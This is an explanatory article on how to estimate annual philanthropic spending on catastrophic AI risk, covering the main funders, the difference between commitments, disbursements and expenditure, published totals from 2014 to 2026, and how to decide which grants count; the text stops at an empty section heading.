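# Estimating annual philanthropic spending on catastrophic AI risk

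## What is being estimated and who gives the money

Philanthropic spending on catastrophic AI risk is the private charitable money spent in one year on research, policy, advocacy and training meant to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing very large-scale disasters, including human extinction. It excludes government research grants and what AI companies spend on the safety of their own products. Published totals range from a few million dollars a year in the mid-2010s to several hundred million for 2025, but some of them measure different things under the looser name "AI safety". For example, a rough tally accompanying *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* reaches $189 million a year, but this includes a $30 million allowance for AI companies and $5 million from the US National Science Foundation. Excluding both leaves $154 million.

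### What people use the figure for

Donors use estimates of annual spending to choose between causes. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of catastrophic AI risk work, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It picks causes for their importance, tractability and neglectedness, and Coefficient Giving (2025) defines neglectedness as the amount of philanthropic resources a cause already attracts. All else equal, a dollar should do more good in a cause that has received less money. For example, donors were giving only $10–15 million a year to reduce lead exposure, under 1% of the funding for tuberculosis or malaria, and this was part of the case for a pooled fund to which twelve partners committed over $125 million. The $10–15 million is a yearly flow and the $125 million is a one-off commitment, so dividing one by the other does not give the growth of the field. It is also easy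 to confuse yearly flows with one-off commitments when counting AI grants.

A low spending estimate is not enough reason to give. Cari Tuna, chair of Coefficient Giving, points out in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that people may neglect a problem because it is hard to make progress on.

Organisations that live on grants use the figure to plan their budgets. A research group deciding whether to hire someone for three years wants to know whether total funding is growing and how many funders contribute to it. For that purpose, an incomplete count can be worse than none. A reader commenting on *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a compilation for effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money), pointed to a separate comparison of 2023 and 2024. That comparison added Founders Pledge, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and many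 smaller funders, and showed a rise in total funding where the narrower count had shown a fall. Those totals cover every cause in the movement, so they do not give the trend for AI, but adding missing funders could reverse that trend too.

People also use the figure to argue about whether the field gets too little or too much money. Tuna argues for giving more because companies have strong commercial reasons to speed up AI capabilities and no comparable reasons to make sure that people deploy the systems safely. Someone who thinks the field gets too much could again point to lead poisoning. Coefficient Giving attributes around a million deaths a year to it, and before the pooled fund, donors gave that cause a small fraction of what AI risk now receives. The two positions differ mainly on how likely an AI catastrophe is and how far an extra dollar reduces the chance of one, which a spending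 total can't settle. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an early count, warned that other measures, such as research outputs or the number of people at work, may matter more than money.

### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures has no staff of its own and supplies most of the money for the grants that Coefficient Giving recommends. AI is one of more than a dozen causes it supports. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts giving across all of them at over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. The organization changed its name partly because of those other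 donors, since many outsiders took Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures to be the same thing (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). Older records list it as Open Philanthropy.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds in which a panel of evaluators recommends how much each applicant should get. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is its main funder, but he also gives through other channels. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports that his donations funded $51 million of grants in 2024, while *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts the fund's total grants that year at $19.86 million. Adding the two figures would count some dollars twice, and using only the smaller would miss more than $30 million.

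The Long-Term Future Fund used donations from the public and larger funders to make small grants, many of them to individuals and new projects. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that the fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, which is roughly $43,000 per grant. EA Funds, its parent organisation, closed the fund in 2026 and replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. The outgoing team's post, *Closing the LTFF*, says that few others made grants in AI safety in 2017, whereas funders are now asking how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies.

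Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give, and also runs the Emerging Challenges Fund, which anyone can donate to. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It is new to grantmaking in this field, and its programme on "AI resilience" covers much more than catastrophic risk.

### The path of a dollar

A donor can put money into a private foundation such as Good Ventures, or into a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity from which the donor can recommend grants later. For tax purposes the donor has then given the money away, but it has not yet funded any work on AI risk and may sit there for years.

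An adviser then finds a use for the money. At Coefficient Giving, an investigator typically spends one to three months on a possible grant, senior staff approve it conditionally, and the organisation recommends it to whichever legal entity will pay, according to its *Grantmaking Process*. Coefficient Giving LLC, which employs most of the staff, generally pays no grants itself. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists the payers as the Good Ventures Foundation, donor-advised funds, a public charity called Coefficient Giving Advisors, and the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) US nonprofit that may lobby without the limits that apply to charities. Good Ventures' tax return will therefore omit some of the money that Coefficient Giving directs.

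The money for a grant may come from a donor other than Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* mentions a private donor who works with the staff on AI safety and farm animal welfare and picks grants one at a time. Coefficient Giving can count such a grant as money it directed, and the donor can count the same grant as a gift.

Payment follows approval fairly quickly. In 2024 the median wait was 22 days for individuals and for US nonprofits other than universities, 40 days for nonprofits abroad, 50 for US universities and 76 for universities elsewhere. (Coefficient Giving's text starts the clock at conditional approval and the heading of its table at formal approval, so these are approximate.)

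Sometimes the recipient is a regrantor, an organisation that receives donations and passes them on as grants. Manifund, a funding website, gives named individuals budgets to grant as they see fit. One of them, Joel Becker, put $150,000 into Lyptus Research, a young AI safety group in Sydney. Regrantors also give money to other regrantors. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says that donations to that fund received before October 2026 go on to Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, each of which makes its own grants. A donor's $100 could therefore appear in the accounts of two intermediaries before it reached anyone who does research.

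Many projects have no charitable status of their own, so their money goes to a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and holds it for them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists the receiving charity for each recommendation. The $1,635,000 it recommends for the AI Policy Institute goes to The Hack Foundation, and the $200,000 for AI Safety Camp, a training programme, goes to a sponsor named Ashgro. Ashgro also receives all the money for six other entries and half the money for another, about $1.6 million in all. Someone looking for AI Safety Camp in US tax returns would need to look under Ashgro.

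The money ultimately pays for people's time. Coefficient Giving caps a university's overheads at 10% of direct costs, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, so at least about $545,000 of a $600,000 university grant should go to salaries, computing and other direct costs.

"Spent in one year" can refer to three different moments on this path:

- A commitment is the full amount that a funder has approved or promised, counted in the year of approval.
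- A disbursement is money actually paid to a recipient, counted in the year of payment.
- An expenditure is money that a recipient spends on the work, counted in the year when people do the work.

In a hypothetical example, a funder approves a $600,000 grant to a university outside the United States on 1 December 2024 and pays it in full on 15 February 2025. The university hires two researchers for two years from 1 July 2025 and spends the money evenly over that period.

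| Year | Commitment | Disbursement | Expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $600,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 2025 | $0 | $600,000 | $150,000 |
| 2026 | $0 | $0 | $300,000 |
| 2027 | $0 | $0 | $150,000 |

All three columns are correct and add up to $600,000, but an estimate for 2025 could include $0, $600,000 or $150,000 for this grant, depending on which record the estimator used. Funders' grant lists mostly show commitments, payers' tax returns show disbursements, and recipients' accounts come closest to showing expenditure.

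Commitments also differ in how firm they are. More than 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient Giving conditionally approves are eventually funded, so counting them at approval introduces almost no error. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the gap between the amounts recommended and paid can be wide. Of the $34.33 million it recommended in the 2025 round, recipients already had $6.15 million when it published the results, and $9.71 million depended on other donors giving matching sums. The fund says some recommendations may never become grants if Tallinn finds them too difficult or slow to complete.

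A recipient of a restricted grant from Coefficient Giving has to return any money it has not spent or "formally committed" by the termination date, unless it gets an extension. "Committed" here refers to the recipient's own contracts, such as a purchase order it has signed but not yet paid, rather than to the funder's much earlier commitment.

### Why no official statistic exists

No government agency publishes this total, and probably none could, since nobody has a duty to report the amounts that make it up. Private donors face no equivalent of the Australian Department of Finance's *Publishing & reporting requirements*, under which officials must record a significant additional payment on a government grant in a public register within 21 calendar days. US nonprofits file public tax returns, but the returns describe organisations and have no category for AI risk. A charity that hosts donor-advised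 funds reports the grants from all its accounts together, without identifying which donor recommended each grant. An individual who pays a researcher directly may leave no public record.

The remaining source is voluntary disclosure, which is better in this field than one might expect. Coefficient Giving publishes the "vast majority" of its grants, usually within a few months, according to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. In rare cases it withholds a grant because publicity could endanger the recipient or make the work much less effective, and it sometimes waits for the recipient to announce the grant first. EA Funds has a public database that lists the fund, project, grantee and amount (*EA Funds has a public grants database*). Totals built from such lists will tend to be too low, especially for recent months. They probably also under-represent politically sensitive work, since Coefficient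 Giving gives political sensitivity as a reason for not disclosing a grant.

### The steps of an estimate

An estimator therefore has to build the number from scattered records. The work goes in this order:

1. Set the scope. The estimator decides which grants count before looking at any totals. This matters most for funders with mixed portfolios: *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counts $13.2 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $19.86 million for 2024 as AI safety, and $4 million of the Long-Term Future Fund's $5.4 million.
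2. Collect the records. These are grant databases, announcements of funding rounds, donors' own summaries and tax returns. It helps to note for each one whether it shows commitments, disbursements or expenditure.
3. Remove double counting. Netting means subtracting transfers between funders so that each dollar counts once. Open Philanthropy, for instance, offered $3.5 million to match donations to the Long-Term Future Fund, and a comment on *EA Funds organisational update* notes that donors had used up the whole offer by December 2023. That money belongs in the total either as Open Philanthropy's gift or as the fund's grants, but not as both.
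4. Assign years. Tallinn left 2024 grants that were "slow to disburse" out of his figure for early 2025, which keeps them in the year of the award. A count of payments would have moved them.
5. Value gifts that are not cash. The $189 million tally starts from a $600 million cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, supposes that only $300 million of it is obtainable, and spreads that over ten years. A $600 million gift thus enters the total as $30 million a year, on two guesses.
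6. Check against recipients. The estimator compares the total with the income and spending that the funded organisations report. If they took in much more than the known grants can explain, and timing does not account for the difference, the likely cause is a donor whom the earlier steps missed.

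## Published estimates from 2014 to 2026

Most published totals are based on what funders report giving. The series that goes back furthest is based on the budgets of the organisations doing the work, and it measures spending more closely than later series do.

### Budgets from 2014 to 2017

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, published by the Centre for Effective Altruism in February 2017, estimated spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. Each figure is the sum of the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. If an organisation also did other work, the Centre counted a share of its budget based on its mix of projects. The Centre tried to count money when people did the work, so it assumed a spending schedule for the Future of Life Institute's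 grants.

This was feasible because the field was tiny. The 2014 total covers little besides the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does technical research. By the end of 2016, MIRI alone had a budget of $1.75 million, as much as the two had spent together in 2014, and more than 50 organisations had some explicit AI safety programme.

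The series isn't purely philanthropic, since it includes safety researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain, at a very rough $300,000 each. The Centre pointed out that a researcher who left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI would add about ten times as much to the total while perhaps doing the same work. Several key researchers moved to companies in 2016, so part of that year's doubling reflects higher salaries. The Centre left out near-term AI policy and mainstream computer science on topics such as verification, even where the results might be useful. It also warned that it might have missed organisations, and that it might have counted some money twice because so much was regranted.

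Stephen McAleese's overview of the AI safety funding situation, the source of the $189 million tally in the previous section, gives the Centre's 2017 figure as about $9 million instead of $10.5 million. The difference probably comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation that had not published its 2017 finances. The Centre assumed that it would spend $1 million, but included that amount only in the pie charts showing how spending was distributed, one of which has $10.5 million in its heading. Without the assumed $1 million, the forecast is $9.5 million, which someone could easily read as "about $9 million" on a chart of spending over time. This explanation is an inference, and the figures do not match exactly.

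The Centre forecast both numbers in February 2017, so neither is a record of actual spending that year. It called the forecast "a very loose guess" and left out the Future of Life Institute's next grant round and a research centre that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was planning.

### Two figures published in 2020

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, estimated that the effective altruism movement spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. It used Open Philanthropy's grants database, so it counted commitments, while the Centre's estimate used budgets. The difference can be large for a single grant. Open Philanthropy gave $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, and a count of commitments assigns the full amount to 2021.

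The rise from $10.5 million in 2017 to $40 million in 2019 therefore does not show a fourfold increase in spending. The field very probably grew a lot in those two years, but the method and scope of the estimates also changed. 80,000 Hours counted only one movement's money and left out company salaries.

For 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* puts spending on reducing AI risk at $10–50 million. The book came out that year, so the estimate can't rest on complete records for 2020. The 80,000 Hours figure falls inside Ord's range, but this is weak confirmation because the top of the range is five times the bottom. The two figures can't show whether spending rose or fell between 2019 and 2020.

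### McAleese's count of the main funders

McAleese published his survey in 2023 and updated it in January 2025 to include grants from 2024. He picked out the AI safety grants in the databases of Open Philanthropy and several other funders and charted them by year from 2014 to 2024. His definition of AI safety is close to catastrophic AI risk work. It covers research aimed at the risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks, and excludes work on employment, fairness, privacy or disinformation. He subtracted Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund, which got about half its money from Open Philanthropy.

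The charted total rose by an average of about $13 million a year, but unevenly, because Open Philanthropy's large multi-year grants made the total jump in some years. The chart's trend line is a moving average that gives the latest year a weight of 40%, so it lags behind the yearly totals when funding changes quickly.

His figures for the three main funders in 2023 are:

- Open Philanthropy: about $46 million
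- Survival and Flourishing Fund: about $30 million
- Long-Term Future Fund: about $4.3 million

These add up to roughly $80 million. If the $46 million still includes the $3.1 million that Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund that year, the sum is $77 million.

For 2022 he also included the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt that November. He estimated its AI safety grants at $32 million up to August, and warned that this could be too high if recipients never got the money. The chart includes cryptocurrency gifts of about $15 million to MIRI and $25 million to the Future of Life Institute, but omits one of $665 million that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. The omitted gift is about twice the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety since 2017. Leaving it out makes the chart more readable and probably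 more informative about a typical year, but this decision about valuation makes the 2021 total several times smaller.

McAleese also listed sources of money that he left out of the chart:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI companies' own safety teams | about $32 million a year |
| Academic research, including a US National Science Foundation programme | $11 million in 2023 |
| The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, set up by AI companies | $10 million, announced in 2023 |
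| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million, announced in 2023 |
| Members of Giving What We Can, who pledge part of their income to charity | about $1 million a year |
| Other individual donors | at least $1 million a year |

The funding McAleese left out totals about $65 million, nearly as much as the three main funders gave. Leaving it out was mostly right for a count of philanthropy, since most of the money comes from companies and government, and some of the rest is already in the chart. For instance, Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the National Science Foundation's $20 million programme, and Giving What We Can recommends the Long-Term Future Fund to its members.

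McAleese's omission of Longview Philanthropy matters more. He considered it a smaller funder that got much of its money from Open Philanthropy. But Longview says it directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, so it may have directed almost $30 million in 2024, the last year he covered. His 2024 figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $19.86 million across all causes, also looks low, since the fund's own chart shows $41 million.

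For these reasons, his philanthropic total of $154 million is probably too low for 2024. It also isn't directly comparable to the $80 million total for 2023, because it includes $30 million a year for the cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute, which the 2023 total leaves out. Comparing the two totals would give a growth rate of over 90%, but a good part of that would come from this difference in accounting.

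### A total implied by climate philanthropy

The highest figure for 2024 comes from a comparison. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts philanthropic funding for climate risk mitigation at about $9–15 billion in 2023, and estimates that this was about 20 times philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024. Dividing by 20 gives the AI figure:

- $9 billion ÷ 20 = $450 million
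- $15 billion ÷ 20 = $750 million

The climate figure is a year older, but this doesn't affect the calculation because the ratio already compares 2023 with 2024. The rounding does affect it. If "about 20" could mean anything from 15 to 25, the range widens to between $360 million and $1 billion. The width of the original range comes entirely from uncertainty about climate giving. Coefficient Giving may well have had a single, fairly precise AI figure in mind, but the article doesn't include that figure or list the funders it covers.

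Even the low end of the range is nearly three times McAleese's estimate of $154 million. Adding the funding he missed from Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund would not make up the difference.

One reason to take the higher figure seriously is that Coefficient Giving knows about its own unpublished grants. It also advises more than 20 individual donors who give significant amounts to AI safety and security, many of whom would not show up in public databases. And it had an incentive to report a smaller total, because the article appeals for new funders and a smaller total would have made the case for giving look stronger. However, "safety and security" may cover more than catastrophic risk, and the ratio was given without a supporting list, so nobody outside the organisation can check it.

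Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, uses the same comparison in *About me and Manifund*, with very different results. He suggests that climate spending, at around $10 billion a year, is about 100 times AI safety spending, which implies $100 million for AI safety. In the same talk he puts AI safety spending in 2025 at roughly $100–500 million, about a thousandth of what society spends on frontier AI. Chen was giving orders of magnitude to make a point about growth, so his figures shouldn't be given any weight in an estimate.

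### The funder bulletin of 2026

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists the main funders, with what each gave in 2025 and what Manifund expects each to give in 2026. It first came out in the summer of 2026 as a guide for people looking for grants, and Manifund keeps revising it. It prints no grand total, but the rows of the edition of 1 November 2026 can be added up:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
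|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | about $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million |
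| Long-Term Future Fund, then Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11 million |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10 million |
| **Sum** | **about $566 million** | **about $1.85 billion** |

Some of these funders are new or little known. AISTOF pools several donors' money for urgent grants, and Astralis pools money for work in Europe and Asia. Lightcone Commons runs grant rounds modelled on those of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has started making grants. The GTR fund belongs to a Berlin foundation.

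The first edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives somewhat lower totals, about $540–555 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. The 2025 total is uncertain because the edition gives only one figure each for AISTOF ($10 million) and the Long-Term Future Fund ($3 million). According to its notes, AISTOF had raised $30 million over three years but had not reported how much it had paid out, so the $10 million was a yearly average that could stand for either year. The notes also mention that the Long-Term Future Fund's past payouts had been higher, which suggests that its $3 million was a forecast for 2026. The November edition removes this uncertainty by giving figures for both funders in both years.

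The 2025 column is the best itemised total for any recent year, but it mixes listed grants, recommendations and estimates. Coefficient Giving's $409 million is the sum of the public grant lists for its AI fund ($324.3 million) and its broader global catastrophic risks fund ($85.0 million). The second list may include work that has little to do with AI. But the lists are incomplete, because Coefficient Giving has said that it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding alone, which is more than the AI fund's list shows. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $35 million largely consists of recommendations, and the figure for AISTOF is an estimate. Astralis has no 2025 figure, although it deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, some of it presumably in 2025.

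Manifund warns that some money may appear in two rows but thinks this makes little difference to the overall picture. That seems right for the 2025 overlap that can be checked. AISTOF made $1.75 million of its grants through Manifund, which is 0.3% of the sum. The risk of double counting is greater in 2026, because Dustin Moskovitz of Good Ventures is personally funding $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, and it is unclear whether Coefficient Giving's $1 billion includes that.

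The sums for 2026 are more than three times those for 2025, but the 2026 figures are much less certain. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is what it plans to allocate to catastrophic risks in general, a wider category than the AI grants that make up most of its 2025 figure. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for all its focus areas, which include animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by 1 November.

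Longview's row shows how rough the forecasts are. The first *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gave a 2026 figure of $350 million. Manifund got this by doubling the increase in the running total on Longview's website, which rose by $177 million, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. The November edition instead uses $200 million, a target from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. But if the $177 million was all new grants, a total of $200 million leaves only $23 million for the rest of the year. Either the new figure is too low or the website's total rose for some reason other than new grants. Using $200 million instead of $350 million lowers the 2026 sum by $150 million, about as much as McAleese's whole philanthropic total for 2024.

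Funding has probably grown a great deal in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has already recommended $63 million in its main 2026 round, up from $34 million in 2025. These figures are published recommendations rather than forecasts.

### Later databases

In August 2026 Manifund also launched Trace, a searchable database of grants. *Announcing Trace* reports that it covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding across more than 4,500 grants and 700 funders, going back to 2003. By 1 November the database had grown to $3.5 billion and more than 4,900 grants. These totals are cumulative, and the database also grows when Manifund adds old grants, so the $700 million increase does not measure three months of giving.

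Anyone can download Trace's grants and add them up by year, which makes it more useful for a new estimate than a fixed total would be. The resulting total would need careful checking. AI assigns most of the cause-area labels, and Manifund says they may be inaccurate. Manifund also enters its own best guesses for funders that don't report their donations. Itemised grants account for only 9% of the $47 million recorded for AISTOF. Trace could also count the same dollar more than once, because it draws on funders' lists, donors' own records and tax returns.

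*Historical EA funding data 2025 update* covers the whole effective altruism movement and groups AI with other work on the long-term future and existential risk. A commenter calculates that funding for this category fell by 13% between 2022 and 2024, but considers the 2025 data too noisy to interpret because totals for a recent year depend heavily on when each funder publishes its grants. The same caution applies to every 2025 figure here.

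The table lists the totals in order of the year they describe. "Derived" marks a figure calculated from published numbers.

| Year | Total | Source | Basis | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* | Expenditure, from budgets | Work on existential risk from AI, including company researchers |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Same | Same | Same |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | Same | Same | Same |
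| 2017 | $10.5 million | Same | Forecast of expenditure | Same, with an assumed $1 million for one organisation |
| 2019 | About $40 million | 80,000 Hours | Commitments, from Open Philanthropy's database | AI safety spending by the effective altruism movement |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | Ord | Range published during the year | Reducing AI risk |
| 2023 | About $80 million (derived) | McAleese | Mostly commitments | Three main funders |
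| 2024 | $154 million (derived) | McAleese | Mostly commitments, plus a tenth of the usable part of one large gift | Philanthropy, without Longview |
| 2024 | $450–750 million (derived) | Coefficient Giving | Ratio to climate philanthropy | AI safety and security philanthropy |
| 2025 | About $566 million (derived) | Manifund | Commitments, recommendations and estimates | Listed funders, with some wider catastrophic risk work |
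| 2026 | About $1.85 billion (derived) | Manifund | Plans and extrapolations | Listed funders, with some of their other causes |

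## Deciding which grants count as catastrophic AI risk work

Two people can start from the same grant records and get different totals because they disagree about which grants to count. McAleese counted $13.2 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round as AI safety. Juan Garcia, who has sorted the fund's 2024 and 2025 recommendations by cause, put about $15 million of the 2024 round under AI in a quick first pass. Garcia's list of grants added up to $1.2 million more than the fund's published total, so judgement explains only part of the difference.

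An estimator can accept the funder's label for a grant, classify the organisation that received it, or read what the grant was for.

### Accepting the funder's label

An estimator who uses labels filters a database by programme and adds up the results. This takes minutes, and anyone who repeats it on the same day gets the same number.

Funders choose labels to organise their own work, so a count based on those labels will include some grants it shouldn't and miss others it should include. Coefficient Giving applied its AI risk label to a $210,552 grant for research on AI consciousness and moral patienthood (whether AI systems can be wronged), according to Longterm Wiki's *Université de Montréal — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. That research concerns harm to AI systems rather than harm from them. Coefficient Giving has also paid for much of its training in technical AI safety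 under a separate capacity-building label.

Searching grant descriptions for "AI" can pick up grants that don't address catastrophic risk. For example, a Coefficient Giving call for proposals on global health in an era of transformative AI covers topics such as access to medicines discovered with AI. Coefficient Giving refers applicants who work on extinction-level threats to another fund.

Some funders don't label their grants as AI work. For funders with several causes, Manifund aims to count only AI safety grants, but its 2025 figure of $35 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund covers the whole round, which also included fertility, longevity and biosecurity. Garcia's figure for AI is $29.4 million. The $5.6 million difference matters to someone studying the fund, but it is only about 1% of the sum of Manifund's figures for all funders that year.

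Labels are therefore good enough for estimating a large total, for tracking the trend at a funder that hasn't changed its labels, and for counting grants from a fund with a narrow remit. The Transformative AI Fund is a good candidate for the last use. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, EA Funds says catastrophic risk is the fund's primary focus and that it expects other topics to be a small minority of grants.

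### Classifying the recipient

Classifying recipients takes longer, but an estimator can reuse a classification when the same organisation gets another grant. For the 2025 round, Garcia looked briefly at the websites of 89 organisations and assigned one or two causes to each. He considered only their work from the previous two years because many past recipients had recently moved into AI, which also means that old classifications go out of date quickly.

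This method suits general support grants, which recipients can spend on any of their work. Nearly all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations are for general support, so reading their stated purposes would add very little information.

Classifying grants by recipient organisation works badly for universities, where one department's work is no guide to another's, and for fiscal sponsors. Garcia's 2024 list has $520,000 for the Players Philanthropy Fund, a fiscal sponsor, under the topic "Other". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) gives the actual recipient as the Tarbell Fellowship, a programme for journalists who cover AI.

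A recipient's other work can also make a grant easy to misclassify. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* criticises two Coefficient Giving grants to professors who were building AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Karthik Narasimhan's project at Princeton got $1,045,620 and Graham Neubig's at Carnegie Mellon got $547,452. Neubig had also co-founded a company that makes a software development agent. Someone who classified grants only by recipient might well leave out both, on the grounds that these professors were making AI more capable.

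### Reading each grant's purpose

Both grants paid for benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do. Open Philanthropy's *Princeton University Software Engineering LLM Benchmark* lists the Princeton grant under risks from advanced AI. Max Nadeau told applicants in a webinar that they might need to build a capable agent to test existing models properly, but that most of the effort should go into measurement. One commenter on the criticism worried that benchmarks speed up research by giving developers a target, but also thought they help people anticipate future developments.

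Those arguments are about whether the grants do good. An estimate of spending should include the grants either way, since the funder paid for the tests because of catastrophic risk. Leaving out grants that the estimator considers mistaken would make the total depend on the estimator's opinion of them.

The recipient's opinions shouldn't decide whether a grant counts either. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist well known for his scepticism about AI catastrophe, led a project that received $863,143, according to Open Philanthropy's *Princeton University AI R&D Benchmark*. The project tests how well AI systems can do AI research, an ability central to many catastrophe scenarios.

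Estimates can vary greatly depending on whether they include evaluations and benchmarks. In a late 2024 classification based mostly on grant titles, these made up 68% of the $28 million in technical AI safety grants that Coefficient Giving had listed so far that year. Excluding them would have reduced the total to about $9 million.

Reading each grant's purpose takes a long time. At ten minutes a grant, the 226 grants that Manifund counts for Coefficient Giving in 2025 would take about 38 hours, and the 4,900 in Trace would take 20 weeks of full-time work. Many descriptions are also only a sentence or two long. It makes sense to save this method for universities, large institutions and the biggest grants. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, eight recommendations of more than $1 million make up a third of the money, and an estimator could check them in an afternoon.

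### Hard cases

Some think tanks, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, work almost entirely on AI policy, while for others AI is one programme among several. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $777,000 in general support for the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank. Only part of that should count, since policy work on competitiveness or copyright isn't catastrophic risk work even when it concerns AI. RAND is far larger but easier to classify, because the fund recommended $1.02 million specifically for its Technology and Security Policy Center, so the estimator only has to classify the centre.

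Career programmes count if they prepare people for catastrophic AI risk work. MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, clearly qualifies. The Centre for Effective Altruism also supports people interested in global health and animal welfare, so only a share of its funding counts. Capacity building as a whole would be hard to treat consistently as a separate category. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* covers fields from alignment to the economics of AI, and the organisation expected many of the resulting grants to pay for some direct work too.

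Whether a forecasting grant counts depends on the subject of the forecasts. The AI Futures Project, which received the largest recommendation of the 2025 round at $2.04 million, makes forecasts about advanced AI. Metaculus, which was recommended for $750,000, hosts forecasts on almost any subject.

Information security work counts when its aim is to stop people stealing advanced models, or to measure or limit very damaging attacks by AI systems. Open Philanthropy's $2,937,000 grant for the *Stanford University LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark* probably qualifies, although the skills the benchmark measures are also useful for ordinary crime. General network security doesn't qualify. Broad programmes need to be split up. The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" work, for example, covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people.

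Work on AI-enabled biological risk overlaps with biosecurity, which has its own funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders of synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences. AI may make such screening more urgent, but there was a good case for it before language models became a concern. A narrow count should include only work on the danger AI adds, such as tests of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. EA Funds applies the same rule to the Transformative AI Fund, which supports biosecurity and nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI.

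It is better to report spending on the welfare of AI systems on a separate line, because a donor comparing efforts to prevent human extinction would not expect to find it in the total. Someone who believes that AI systems might suffer in vast numbers could reasonably call that a catastrophe, but it is a separate problem from the danger AI systems pose to people. Some funders pay for work on both. Macroscopic Ventures includes AI welfare in its AI safety work. Longview Philanthropy's *Digital Sentience Fund* supports consciousness research and people entering the field, and Longview also invited proposals on the moral status and legal position of AI systems (*New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (2026)).

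Academic research on robustness (making models behave reliably on unusual or hostile inputs) and interpretability (working out what happens inside them) is harder to classify, because two scientists can do nearly identical work for different reasons. In *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, the Centre for Effective Altruism chose projects that were self-described as AI safety or that people in the field identified as such. This method no longer works well, because funders now recruit researchers from outside the field. In its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research, which had a budget of about $40 million, Open Philanthropy welcomed researchers who had hardly thought about the topics before. The funder's reason for paying is a better test. It includes an outsider's robustness project that Coefficient Giving funded because of catastrophic risk, and excludes a similar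 project that a foundation funded to make medical software more reliable.

### Grants that also address present harms

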